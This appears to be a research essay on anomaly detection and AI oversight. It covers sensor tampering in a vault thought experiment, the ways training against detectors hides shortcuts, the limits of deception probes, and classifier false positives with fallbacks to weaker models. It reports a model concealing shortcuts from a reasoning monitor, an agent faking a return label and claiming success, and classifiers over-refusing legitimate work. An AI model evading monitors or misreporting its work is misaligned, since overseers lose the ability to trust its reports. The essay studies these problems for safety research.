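If the owner picks at random from the 279 plans that pass, there is a 32% chance of picking one that tampers. Without the detector the chance would be 90%, so the detector helps a lot. But an owner who has heard that it misses only 1% of tampering plans may mistake that figure for the share of passing plans that tamper, and so expect a risk of about 1%.

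Now suppose the robber is good with locks, so the familiar plans no longer save the diamond. That leaves 180 passing plans, half of which involve tampering. If the detector also flags every new honest plan, only the 90 tampering plans are left, and an owner who insists on a passing plan is certain to get tampering. The detector catches 99% of tampering in every case, but the risk rises because fewer honest plans pass.

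In general, let T be the number of tampering plans and m the share of them that the detector misses. Let H be the number of honest plans that would succeed and h the share of those that pass. The share of passing plans that tamper is

Tm / (Tm + Hh).

As Hh shrinks towards zero, this share approaches 1 for any detector that misses anything. A shortage of honest plans makes the AI less useful, and unless the detector is perfect (m = 0), it also makes the owner less safe. To reduce the risk to 1% on the night when familiar plans fail, the detector would have to catch about 99.99% of tampering.

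### How long to keep looking

The owner can also stop searching and accept that nothing has passed. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what this choice does to a language model that generates many answers and submits one that an imperfect checker accepts. Let a be the chance that a single try is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted, correct or not. If the tries are independent and the system picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance that it submits a correct one after N tries is

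(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor, the chance that at least one try gets accepted, approaches 1 as N grows, while the first factor doesn't depend on N. More tries make it more likely that something passes, but they don't improve the quality of what passes.

In the vault, with all three kinds of plan available, a is 0.0189 and s is 0.0279. If each proposal is a random draw, the results are:

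| Most plans the owner will consider | Nothing passes | Owner takes an honest plan | Owner takes a tampering plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| 100 | 6% | 64% | 30% |
| No limit | 0% | 68% | 32% |

An owner who considers one plan a night acts on tampering about one night in 100, while one who keeps searching until a plan passes does so about one night in three. The first owner's frequent refusals may be unacceptable when there is a robber in the building, but they are why the risk in the top row is low.

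Longer searches also tend to have worse outcomes. The owner needs about 36 proposals on average to find one that passes when all three kinds of plan work, 56 when the familiar ones fail, and 111 when the detector flags every new honest plan too. The owner may not know which case applies, but the number of rejections is a clue.

A model in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows how strong this clue can be. In it, the same imperfect checker judges answers to easy tasks, which a generator often gets right, and hard tasks, which it usually gets wrong. Suppose the generator is right half the time on easy tasks and 5% of the time on hard ones, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. Then 10% of accepted answers are wrong on easy tasks, compared with 68% on hard ones. If half of all tasks are hard and nobody knows which, an answer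 accepted on the first try is wrong 23% of the time, but one accepted only on the fifth try is wrong 51% of the time. The owner of the vault should therefore trust a plan less if the detector rejected many others before it.

### What the numbers assume

The counts of plans are invented, and a different mix would give a different risk. If only 90 of the plans involved tampering, the detector would miss about one of them, and tampering would be rare among the plans that passed. The risk is high in the example because the detector sometimes fails and tampering is much easier to find than honest success.

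The example also treats every proposal as an independent draw, but real tries are often less varied. In Iyengar's data, the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. An owner may similarly have nights when the AI has no honest plan, and on those nights a longer search can only find tampering.

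Picking at random among the passing plans is another simplification, since a search normally takes the plan with the highest score. Iyengar shows that the quality of the result then depends on the very top of the score range, and can be better or worse than the average among accepted answers. There is some reason to expect it to be worse than average in the vault, because a tampering plan can show the picture that scores best, while honest footage shows whatever is there, including dust and bad lighting.

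Iyengar's results on MATH show that a system can generate correct answers far more often than it selects them. With enough tries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems. When the system chose each answer by majority vote, its accuracy stayed near 43%.

The owner could run the detector several times on each plan. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), repeated independent checks of one candidate can make a checker more reliable, but drawing new candidates until one passes gives no such guarantee.

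Repeated checks help only if the detector's mistakes vary from one run to the next. If a tampering plan has a 20% chance of passing each check, a majority vote over three independent checks cuts that to about 10%. But if the plan has an 80% chance of passing each check, the vote raises that to about 90%, so voting makes the detector's worst mistakes more consistent. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Adding judges lowered the best precision the system could reach on that benchmark, though not on a set of science questions.

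### Primes that end in 5

Christiano's analogy with prime numbers shows that a search can get a wrong answer past even a test that is almost always right. Every prime passes Fermat's test whatever base is used, but so do Carmichael numbers such as 561, which aren't prime. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers, so more than 99% of the numbers that always pass are prime.

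Now suppose somebody wants a prime that ends in 5. Below 10,000, only three numbers that end in 5 pass the test: 5, 1,105 and 2,465. Only 5 is prime, so if the number must also have more than one digit, every candidate that passes is composite. Honest plans that defeat an expert robber may be just as rare, in which case the plans that pass would mostly be dishonest ones that the check missed.

Some composite numbers pass Fermat's test for a reason much like the one that makes primes pass. A number n with no repeated prime factors passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime p that divides n. A prime meets this condition automatically, since its only prime factor is itself. The composite number 561 has prime factors 3, 11 and 17, and it also meets the condition because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

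Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 561 were prime. The Rabin–Miller test exposes this coincidence with a small extra check: it keeps halving the exponent. If 561 were prime, the first remainder other than 1 would have to be 560. But 2²⁸⁰ leaves 1 and 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 561 cannot be prime. A detector with an equally good extra check could separate the honest plans from the tampering, and the search would stop being dangerous.

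### Can every impostor be exposed?

Nobody knows whether such an addition always exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that some efficient procedure can always tell which of two clearly distinct mechanisms produced an output. In comments under ARC's post, Christiano gave several cases that support this.

One of his cases concerns the determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc. A grid with 0 and 0 above 3 and 5 has a determinant of zero because its top row contains only zeros. A grid with 2 and 4 above 3 and 6 also has a determinant of zero, but only because 2 × 6 happens to equal 4 × 3. Replacing every nonzero number with a random one distinguishes the two cases, because the first determinant stays at zero while the second almost certainly changes. This also works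 on large grids, where the reason for a zero is much harder to see.

Another case comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* considers how to tell whether a particular arrangement of cells was caused by a glider or arose by coincidence. In Christiano's version, a program reports only whether any cell on the right-hand edge ever switches on. Someone watching the whole grid can easily see whether a glider was responsible.

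These examples are encouraging, but Christiano put the chance of a useful version at only about 20%. One reason is that the claim covers every possible computation, so it would have consequences for number theory and many other fields, and most claims that broad turn out to be false. Another is that the lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence, because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to say what would count as a counterexample.

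A procedure might also exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose a program gives a positive answer if either of two conditions holds, but its code has been scrambled so thoroughly that no reader can see the conditions. Unscrambling the code would show which condition was responsible, but readers may have no way to do that. So Christiano was also interested in a stronger claim, that the procedure's description never needs to be much longer than that of the original computation. For prime numbers, he imagined a short instruction that points to parts of Fermat's test and randomises them to produce a better test. He said that finding such an instruction would make him meaningfully more optimistic, because primes look like the hardest case.

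If some distinct mechanisms are impossible to tell apart efficiently, no improvement to the detector will eliminate all its misses. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that the problem would extend beyond anomaly detection. Developers couldn't train a model to report tampering that no feasible procedure could recognise, however much they rewarded honesty, and studying the model's internals would fail for the same reason. Any method that kept working as AI systems grew more capable would have to use some further property of tampering, although ARC thought developers might manage without one for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems.

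One candidate for that property is that tampering may take deliberate effort. Developers could strengthen the sensors until a plan would almost never fool them unless it was designed to. Suppose this cut the number of tampering plans from 9,000 to 9 on the night when familiar plans fail. The same detector would miss an average of 0.09 of them and still pass 90 honest plans, so only about one passing plan in 1,000 would tamper.

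That improvement depends on where the plans come from. An AI that is good at reaching goals will propose more plans that save the diamond, but it may also propose more that fool the cameras. The overseer would need to tell whether the part of the AI that proposes plans was targeting the cameras. ARC saw this as the main obstacle. If a predictor can forecast good footage without distinguishing the mechanisms behind it, a planner may also be able to find successful plans without distinguishing them.

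### Training a model against the flags

When an overseer rejects plans from a fixed list, the remaining plans don't change. Training is different because it changes the model that generates the list.

Suppose developers penalise the model whenever the detector flags one of its plans, and continue until it proposes only the 279 plans that pass, each equally often. Tampering falls from 90% of its proposals to 32%, the same share as for the owner who searches without limit. But the detector, which flagged 99% of the model's tampering before training, now flags none of it. The owner also loses a clear warning that something is wrong, because the detector had flagged 97% of all the AI's proposals on the original list.

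This is an extreme case, but ordinary training has a similar effect. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a very simple model, essentially a table of action probabilities, with a reward that depended on each action's hidden quality. Traits that the reward didn't depend on became more common if they tended to accompany high quality and rarer if they tended to accompany low quality. A trait that no action had at the start couldn't spread. When developers penalise flags, going unflagged is part of what earns the reward, so any tampering that the detector already misses can spread in the same way.

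Google reported a real case of this kind of pressure in October 2026. It analysed an existing small training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that over the course of training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Since shortcuts as a whole seem to have become more common, the number that went unmentioned probably more than tripled.

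Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

A detector that examines a model's internal activity might hold up better, because some computation must produce a shortcut even when the model doesn't write about it. An ideal detector would respond to that computation, so the model could avoid a flag only by changing its behaviour. Existing detectors use approximations, and training can make an approximation stop matching the behaviour it stands for.

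*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this by training some language models against probes of internal activity that detect harmful answers, and another against probes for dishonesty. When the probes were left unchanged during training, they soon stopped tracking the behaviour, and the models remained harmful. When the probes were updated after every training step, the models became much less harmful and more honest, and new probes could still detect both properties afterwards. Google's result therefore doesn't mean that training against a detector always hides the problem. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites earlier work on lie detectors in which training produced either honest models or models that evaded the detector, depending on the set-up.

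The successful version may be hard to apply to sensor tampering. The researchers updated their harmfulness probes using 750 harmful answers and 750 harmless ones, all labelled in advance. An overseer with only a trusted set has no labelled examples of tampering. Cases of partly failed tampering, like those Roger and colleagues used, could supply some examples, but only of tampering that left visible traces.

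An overseer who uses flags only to reject plans, and never to train the model, avoids this problem, but that restriction is harder to keep than it sounds. Christiano suggests retraining a model on a case that the detector flagged, which would turn the flag into a training signal. Developers could create the same pressure without penalizing flags in training, by training several versions of a model and deploying the one that gets the fewest flags. They would be tempted to do so if the detector flagged most of the useful work, because the version with the fewest flags would also be the easiest to sell.

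## How much harmless behaviour do real detectors flag?

Experiments can help show whether a detector would flag most of the useful work. Researchers have built many detectors that read a model's internal activity. They usually measure how well these detectors separate bad cases from good ones, but seldom how much new and harmless work an overseer would lose by acting on the flags.

### Alice and Bob

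Johnston and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests, using "quirky" models. They fine-tuned two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on twelve sets of questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. In the addition task, which Keenan and colleagues later reused, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36.

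With only two names, a detector could succeed by flagging every answer whose prompt did not mention Alice. The researchers therefore used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names and questions that did not appear in the trusted set. On nearly every task, the extra names made Bob's answers harder to detect, or at least no easier.

They tried more than a dozen detectors. One measured how far the model's internal activity was from its average on the trusted set, allowing for how much that activity normally varies. Another checked whether the activity on a new question lay in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours did. Others estimated which parts of the network had the most effect on the answer, counted internal features that had never been active on the trusted set, or checked whether rephrasing the question changed the answer.

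The researchers compared detectors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen Bob answer a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen Alice answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The best detector that used only the trusted set averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama across the tasks. A detector that also used the unlabelled test cases as a group averaged 0.94 and 0.79. But an overseer who has to stop the first bad action cannot wait for a group of cases to build up.

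Results varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

An overseer could not just use the best detector for each task, because finding it requires labelled examples of Bob's behaviour. The choice of detector can matter a lot. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, one detector scored 0.96 on Mistral and another 0.51.

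Some failures occurred because Llama did not always learn Bob's faulty rule, which left the detectors with little to find. But it did learn the rule for city populations and for sentiment, and the detectors still did poorly on both. In general, the detectors worked when the model's activity for Alice and for Bob already formed well-separated clusters, and failed otherwise.

Switching to another detector often helped little, because most drew the same distinctions. The results of two methods based on internal activity had a correlation of 0.97. Methods that estimated which parts of the network affected the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve performance. Johnston and colleagues concluded that detectors like these may be useful when little is at stake, but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them for high-stakes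 decisions.

Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the detectors flagged those cases about as well as they flagged his mistakes. On Mistral, the detector that measured distance from the trusted average scored 0.83 when Alice and Bob agreed and 0.79 when they disagreed. The researchers counted this as success, since a detector of mechanisms should respond to how the model reaches an answer. But an overseer who rejected every flagged answer would discard correct answers because the model reached them in an unusual way.

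### What a high score can hide

The practical value of a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 depends on which cases it ranks wrongly. Suppose a detector scores 98% of tampering plans above every honest plan and the other 2% below every honest plan. Its AUROC is 0.98, and the overseer can catch 98% of tampering with no false positives.

Suppose another detector scores every tampering plan above 98% of honest plans but below the other 2%. Its AUROC is also 0.98. If the overseer is willing to flag only 1% of honest plans, this detector catches no tampering. To catch any, the overseer must reject the strangest 2% of honest plans, which may well include a clever new defence.

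Real detectors usually fall between these extremes. The following figures assume that the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow two bell curves of the same width:

| AUROC | Harmful cases caught when 1% of harmless cases are flagged | Harmless cases flagged when 99% of harmful cases are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.85 | 19% | 81% |
| 0.94 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 28% |
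| 0.999 | 98% | 2% |

The first three rows roughly match the best averages in the quirky-model study. If real scores followed this pattern, an overseer using those detectors would have to reject more than half of the harmless cases to catch nearly all the bad behaviour.

The drop can be steeper in practice. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, sometimes under pressure such as a broken tool or a notice from someone claiming authority. A language model judged from each transcript whether the agent had misled its user. The researchers also trained probes on the internal activity of a separate open model as it processed the transcripts.

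Their probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless turns, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 runs that contained false claims. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. A cautious overseer would choose 5%, but that rate applies to each turn, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. An honest run of that length would have 0.8 false positives on average, though these may cluster in a few runs.

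In one task, agents had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own "return label" file, sent it, reported success and got the higher score for completing the task. Bad actions can therefore look valuable, and an overseer who used task scores to measure the value lost by rejecting actions would overestimate it.

Better training can improve a probe considerably. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, about half of which contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false. They tested these probes on agents that did ordinary computer work while secretly pursuing a side task the user had not asked for. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agents'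 actions.

At a strict threshold, the gap can be much larger than one percentage point. When the researchers allowed false positives on 1% of innocent steps, one of their probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after sabotage began than the language model Kimi K3 did. This comparison covered only one agent, Qwen3.5-397B.

The researchers set each threshold using the innocent steps in the test itself, so the false positive rate was 1% by construction. An overseer has to choose a threshold beforehand, and the rate on new work may differ. Even if it stayed at 1%, a task with 100 innocent steps would produce one false positive on average.

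These probes read the agent's activity after a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for. On the longer tasks, this question caused false positives, so the researchers used a more specific one about a hidden side task. That helps an overseer who knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but anomaly detection was appealing because the overseer would not need to know. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

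A probe that works on one kind of deception may fail on another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes pick up accidental features of their training data, and that a standard probe performed poorly across varied examples of deception.

### Harmless but new

Deception probes learn from labelled examples, so their training doesn't inherently lead them to flag an action merely because it is new. A detector built only from trusted cases has more trouble distinguishing new honest actions from deceptive ones, and researchers have rarely tested how often it flags the honest ones.

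The measurement tampering benchmark that Roger and colleagues published in 2023 came close to measuring this. Its honest vault programs included unfamiliar actions, so a detector that flagged everything new would have done badly. Across the benchmark's four sets of tasks, no technique was close to reliably matching a detector trained on the true answers. The scores measured only how well a technique ranked examples, so they do not show what share of honest programs an overseer would reject at a particular threshold.

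The quirky-model study leaves a similar gap. All its test questions were hard, so its AUROC measures how well the detector separates Alice's answers from Bob's on hard questions. Suppose the trusted answers, which are to easy questions, have strangeness scores of around 10, while on hard questions Alice's answers score around 50 and Bob's around 60. The detector would separate Alice's answers from Bob's almost perfectly. But if the overseer used the trusted set to choose a threshold of 20, the detector would flag every answer to a hard question, including all of Alice's.

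Two of the tasks happened to include a large harmless change. On the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set, and over 99% were "false" in the test set. This may be one reason no detector averaged above 0.64 on Mistral for that task. The city population questions had a similar reversal, yet the best detector scored 0.99 on the same model. An overseer would have trouble predicting when a harmless change will defeat a detector.

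More recent work detects bad mechanisms better but does not settle this problem. Keenan and colleagues developed a method that makes a long series of small random changes to a model's weights and records whether the model's errors on a new case rise and fall together with its errors on trusted cases. If they do, the cases probably depend on the same mechanism.

They tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In one language model, the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer. Detectors that compared internal activity had AUROC scores between 0.45 and 0.76, while the new method scored 0.98. It also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on the addition task. But the trusted and test questions in that experiment were equally difficult, so it did not test the detector on a shift from easy cases to hard ones.

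On images, the researchers used a rating that penalises false positives:

(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2.

Their best detector for checking images one at a time had an average rating of 0.93. If an attack always succeeds without a detector, that rating means the attack's remaining success rate and the loss of accuracy on clean images add up to about 14 percentage points. Even that result is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its best rating, which an overseer could not do without knowing which images contained a trigger.

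In another experiment, Keenan and colleagues treated unfamiliar images as anomalies for the detector to catch. A modified version of their method had AUROC scores of 0.85 to 0.94 with a classifier trained on ten kinds of object. Rejecting those images makes sense because the classifier may have no correct label for them. But if a detector is equally sensitive to unfamiliar plans, it will also flag honest new defences.

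The researchers suggest setting the threshold so that the detector flags a chosen share of trusted cases, such as 5%. That controls false positives only for new cases that resemble the trusted ones. The method is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per case for a model with eight billion parameters. Checking 10,000 plans would take a high-end graphics processor three days. They propose running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the cases it flags.

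AUROC, like the overall false positive rate, gives every harmless case the same weight. None of these results can therefore show whether an overseer who rejects flagged actions would lose routine ones or the few that made the system worth using.

### Safety classifiers in daily use

Commercial AI services provide some evidence about which harmless work a cautious system blocks, but their safety classifiers screen for dangerous content rather than unusual mechanisms.

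*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system at Anthropic in which separate models check users' requests and the main model's responses. A language model generates training examples from developers' rules about which content is allowed. Developers prioritised blocking misuse in the first version, which refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

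After a redesign, a system with the same broad rules refused about 1.7% of traffic. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that further reduces both the flag rate, to 0.05% of traffic, and the compute needed. It uses about a fortieth as much compute as an intermediate design, which used about 50% more than the earlier classifiers. The earlier classifiers added 23.7% to compute, so these ratios suggest the new system adds around 1%, though the systems guarded different models.

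Much of the saving in compute comes from a probe that reads the main model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. A flag from the probe leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the system can tolerate many false positives from the probe. An overseer of plans could copy this arrangement, but it would help only if the second check could recognise an honest plan.

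The first redesign worked partly because the developers greatly expanded the list of harmless subjects in the rules. People can usually tell from reading a chemistry question whether blocking it was a mistake, but the vault's owner cannot judge an unfamiliar sequence of robot movements this way. The fall from 44% to less than 2% therefore shows how much developers can reduce false positives they can recognise, but gives little idea of how many would remain for a mechanistic anomaly detector.

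Most traffic on a chat service is ordinary, so a low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate for specialists. Sharma and colleagues also tested their classifiers on legitimate chemistry questions. The false positive rate was 1.5% for questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 26% for those from GPQA, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. If questions like those in GPQA made up 1% of traffic and the classifiers blocked nothing else, only 0.26% of traffic would be blocked.

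Professional chemists are more likely to need help with difficult questions, so the false positives in this case probably did fall on the more valuable work. But a classifier that looks for dangerous content may have flagged these questions because advanced chemistry has more in common with weapons chemistry, rather than because the questions were novel.

The price of caution differs between models as well. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives refusal rates for models that had to screen biological sequences for hazards:

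| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet refused slightly more of the toxins than Opus, but more than five times as many harmless sequences. Haiku had only one false positive, a harmless sequence it rejected for containing invalid codes, but it also let every toxin through. When Sonnet or Opus refused a sequence, it may have been following a policy of avoiding the subject rather than judging the sequence dangerous.

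Anthropic deliberately accepted more false positives when it released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model. In a post about its biology safeguards, the company wrote that it had expected to block many legitimate biology questions because misuse could be catastrophic. Blocked questions went to a weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut these blocks by about 85% in August. It continued to bar dual-use work, which can be used for good or harm, in fields such as virology and toxicology, so the restrictions still cover research that could be valuable to medicine.

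Security work involves the same trade-off. Anthropic uses what it calls a safety margin, so its classifiers let through only requests that look very clearly safe. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for previous models. When it later introduced a new security classifier for Fable 5, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

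Anthropic said it chose a wider margin for the next version, Fable 5.1, because the model was better at tasks relevant to cyberattacks. The company had reduced false positives since Fable 5's launch, but the classifiers were still more likely to block a request than those for Claude Opus 5. This suggests that better classifiers will not necessarily block less harmless work, because developers may widen the margin again as their models become more dangerous. These comparisons do not show what share of legitimate security work the classifiers block.

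Detectors can also block useful safety work. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to use Claude Opus 5.5 and other commercial models to monitor agents for sabotage. The providers blocked so many requests that these models did worse than the best open-weight monitors.

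## What can be done when nothing useful passes?

When commercial providers blocked Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage monitoring, the researchers could still use open-weight models. An overseer whose detector flags every useful plan also needs a fallback. They can refuse the task, give it to a weaker system or to people, or examine a flagged plan more closely. The merit of each option depends on how much of the lost value it recovers and whether it still requires the overseer to understand the flagged plan.

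### Refusing the task

Someone can reject a flagged plan without understanding it, but doing so gives up any value the plan had. How bad that loss is depends on what happens while nobody acts.

Some tasks only offer a gain, so rejecting the AI's action leaves nobody worse off than before. If an AI designs a better battery and the detector flags the design, people keep using the batteries they have, and the design can wait until somebody learns how to check it.

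Other tasks keep an essential service running. Suppose an AI operates the pumps for a town that has 12 hours of water in its tanks. If engineers can take over within four hours, a refusal costs the town little more than their overtime. But if a replacement crew needs three days, the town has no water for 60 hours. The longer the AI does the job well, the less practice anyone else gets, so a later refusal can do more harm.

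Refusal is most dangerous in defence against an active threat, because an opponent can choose when to strike. Suppose a security AI refuses to act for one hour in every hundred, and burglars turn up at random in one hour in every thousand. Burglars will then arrive during a refusal about once in 11 years. A burglar who knows how to make the AI refuse can cause a refusal on the first night, perhaps by attacking in a way that calls for an unfamiliar defence. Outsiders may also be able to trigger the safety checks on commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, those checks cover web pages and files that the model reads, so material the user never typed can cause a block.

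Christiano's warning that even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe therefore applies to the pumps and the burglar, but hardly to the battery. He wrote in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post that overseers in such situations would need another mechanism, but did not say what it might be. Westover, who has proposed mathematical conjectures about anomaly detection, similarly worries about turning off an AI that people rely on for something important. Westover also expects many of a deployed model's inputs to differ somewhat from its training data, and so rules out any solution that flags a large share of its behaviour.

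In the decision model for a single choice, the harm from doing nothing adds to G, the value lost by rejecting a harmless action. If doing nothing causes a harm of 50 instead of 0, G rises from 1 to 51. If the flagged action has a 1% chance of being harmful, rejecting it is then right only if L, the harm it would do, is above about 5,000 instead of 99.

In June 2026, a legal order rather than a detector led to a real shutdown. The US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the organisations that used Mythos 5 for cyber defence. Two weeks later, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned after 19 days. The models had been out for only three days when they were suspended,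 so few people can have come to depend on them, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. A town would be hit much harder if its only pump operator went offline for 19 days.

### Giving the task to a weaker system

An overseer who doesn't trust the strongest system's plan can ask a weaker, more trusted system for another one. The gap in ability between the two systems can be expressed as a delay. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks into a measure of general ability called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a weaker system that scores 7 points below the best one is about six months behind it.

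For an optional gain, a six-month delay may be all that the overseer loses. The better battery arrives half a year late. But a task with a deadline might fail altogether, and the chance of failure depends on how hard the task is. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark to show how the expected score rises with the index. If such a curve also describes the chance of success at a task, and each point on the index multiplies the odds of success by 1.35, a gap of 7 points has these effects:

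| Task | Stronger system succeeds | System 7 points lower succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Hard for the weaker system | 89% | 50% |
| Hard for both | 50% | 11% |

The weaker system is a good substitute on easy tasks but a poor one on the tasks where people most need the stronger system.

Several developers already use fallbacks of this kind. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, which Anthropic expected to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5 scores 162.5 on the index and Opus 4.8 scores 157.7, a gap of about four months of progress. Release dates give a similar figure, since the first model to outscore Opus 4.8 came out about three months before Fable 5.

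OpenAI has done the same in Codex, its coding tool. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that the system sends requests that look like suspicious cyber activity to GPT-5.2 and shows the user a notice. GPT-5.2 is 2.9 points behind GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, and 5.4 points behind GPT-5.5, released in April. Those gaps correspond to delays of about two and a half months and four and a half months. The delay grows if a developer improves the main model but keeps the same fallback.

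The index can also understate the loss, because it measures general ability. Since August 2026, blocked biology requests to Fable 5 have gone to Claude Opus 5, which scores only 0.9 points lower. That gap would mean a delay of about three weeks, and the margins of error are wide enough that the two models may be equally capable overall. But Anthropic uses Opus 5 for these requests because it is less capable in biology. A biologist with a legitimate project may lose much more than three weeks' progress, because Opus 5 is weaker in the same skill that made Fable 5 both dangerous and useful.

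### What users lose

Independent tests give some idea of the loss. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, reports two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI. One set counted each of Fable 5's refusals as a failure, and the other let Opus 4.8 answer instead:

| Test | Refusals count as failures | Opus 4.8 answers instead |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 55.56% | 93.18% |
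| Vals Index, the company's overall measure | 74.92% | 75.14% |

The fallback recovered nearly 38 percentage points on the science questions, which Opus 4.8 can mostly answer. The overall measure barely changed, so a developer looking only at it could think refusals hardly affect performance. On Humanity's Last Exam, another set of difficult questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 scored highest even though it refused and used the fallback on 9% of tasks.

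The loss is larger on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where its safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8, sometimes partway through. The two sets of tasks were different, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty, but Opus 4.8 working alone also did worse than Fable 5, at 15.8%.

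A single flag can also affect the work that follows it. In Anthropic's apps, a conversation switched to the weaker model stays there until the user changes it back, and the same request may then cause another switch. Suppose an unattended task has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of a false positive. On average, the stronger model would do 99% of the work if the weaker one took over only for flagged steps, but only 63% if the weaker one did the rest of the task after the first flag.

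A fallback model may also refuse a request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which has its own safety systems. If Opus 4.8 also blocks the request, the user can reword it and try again. There is no fallback for attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning.

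### Why should the weaker system be safer?

The danger in these services comes mostly from the person asking. A weaker model is safer because it gives a would-be attacker less help, and the developer can restore the full service to people it has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same underlying model with two different sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Vetting recovers much of the lost value without anyone having to understand each request.

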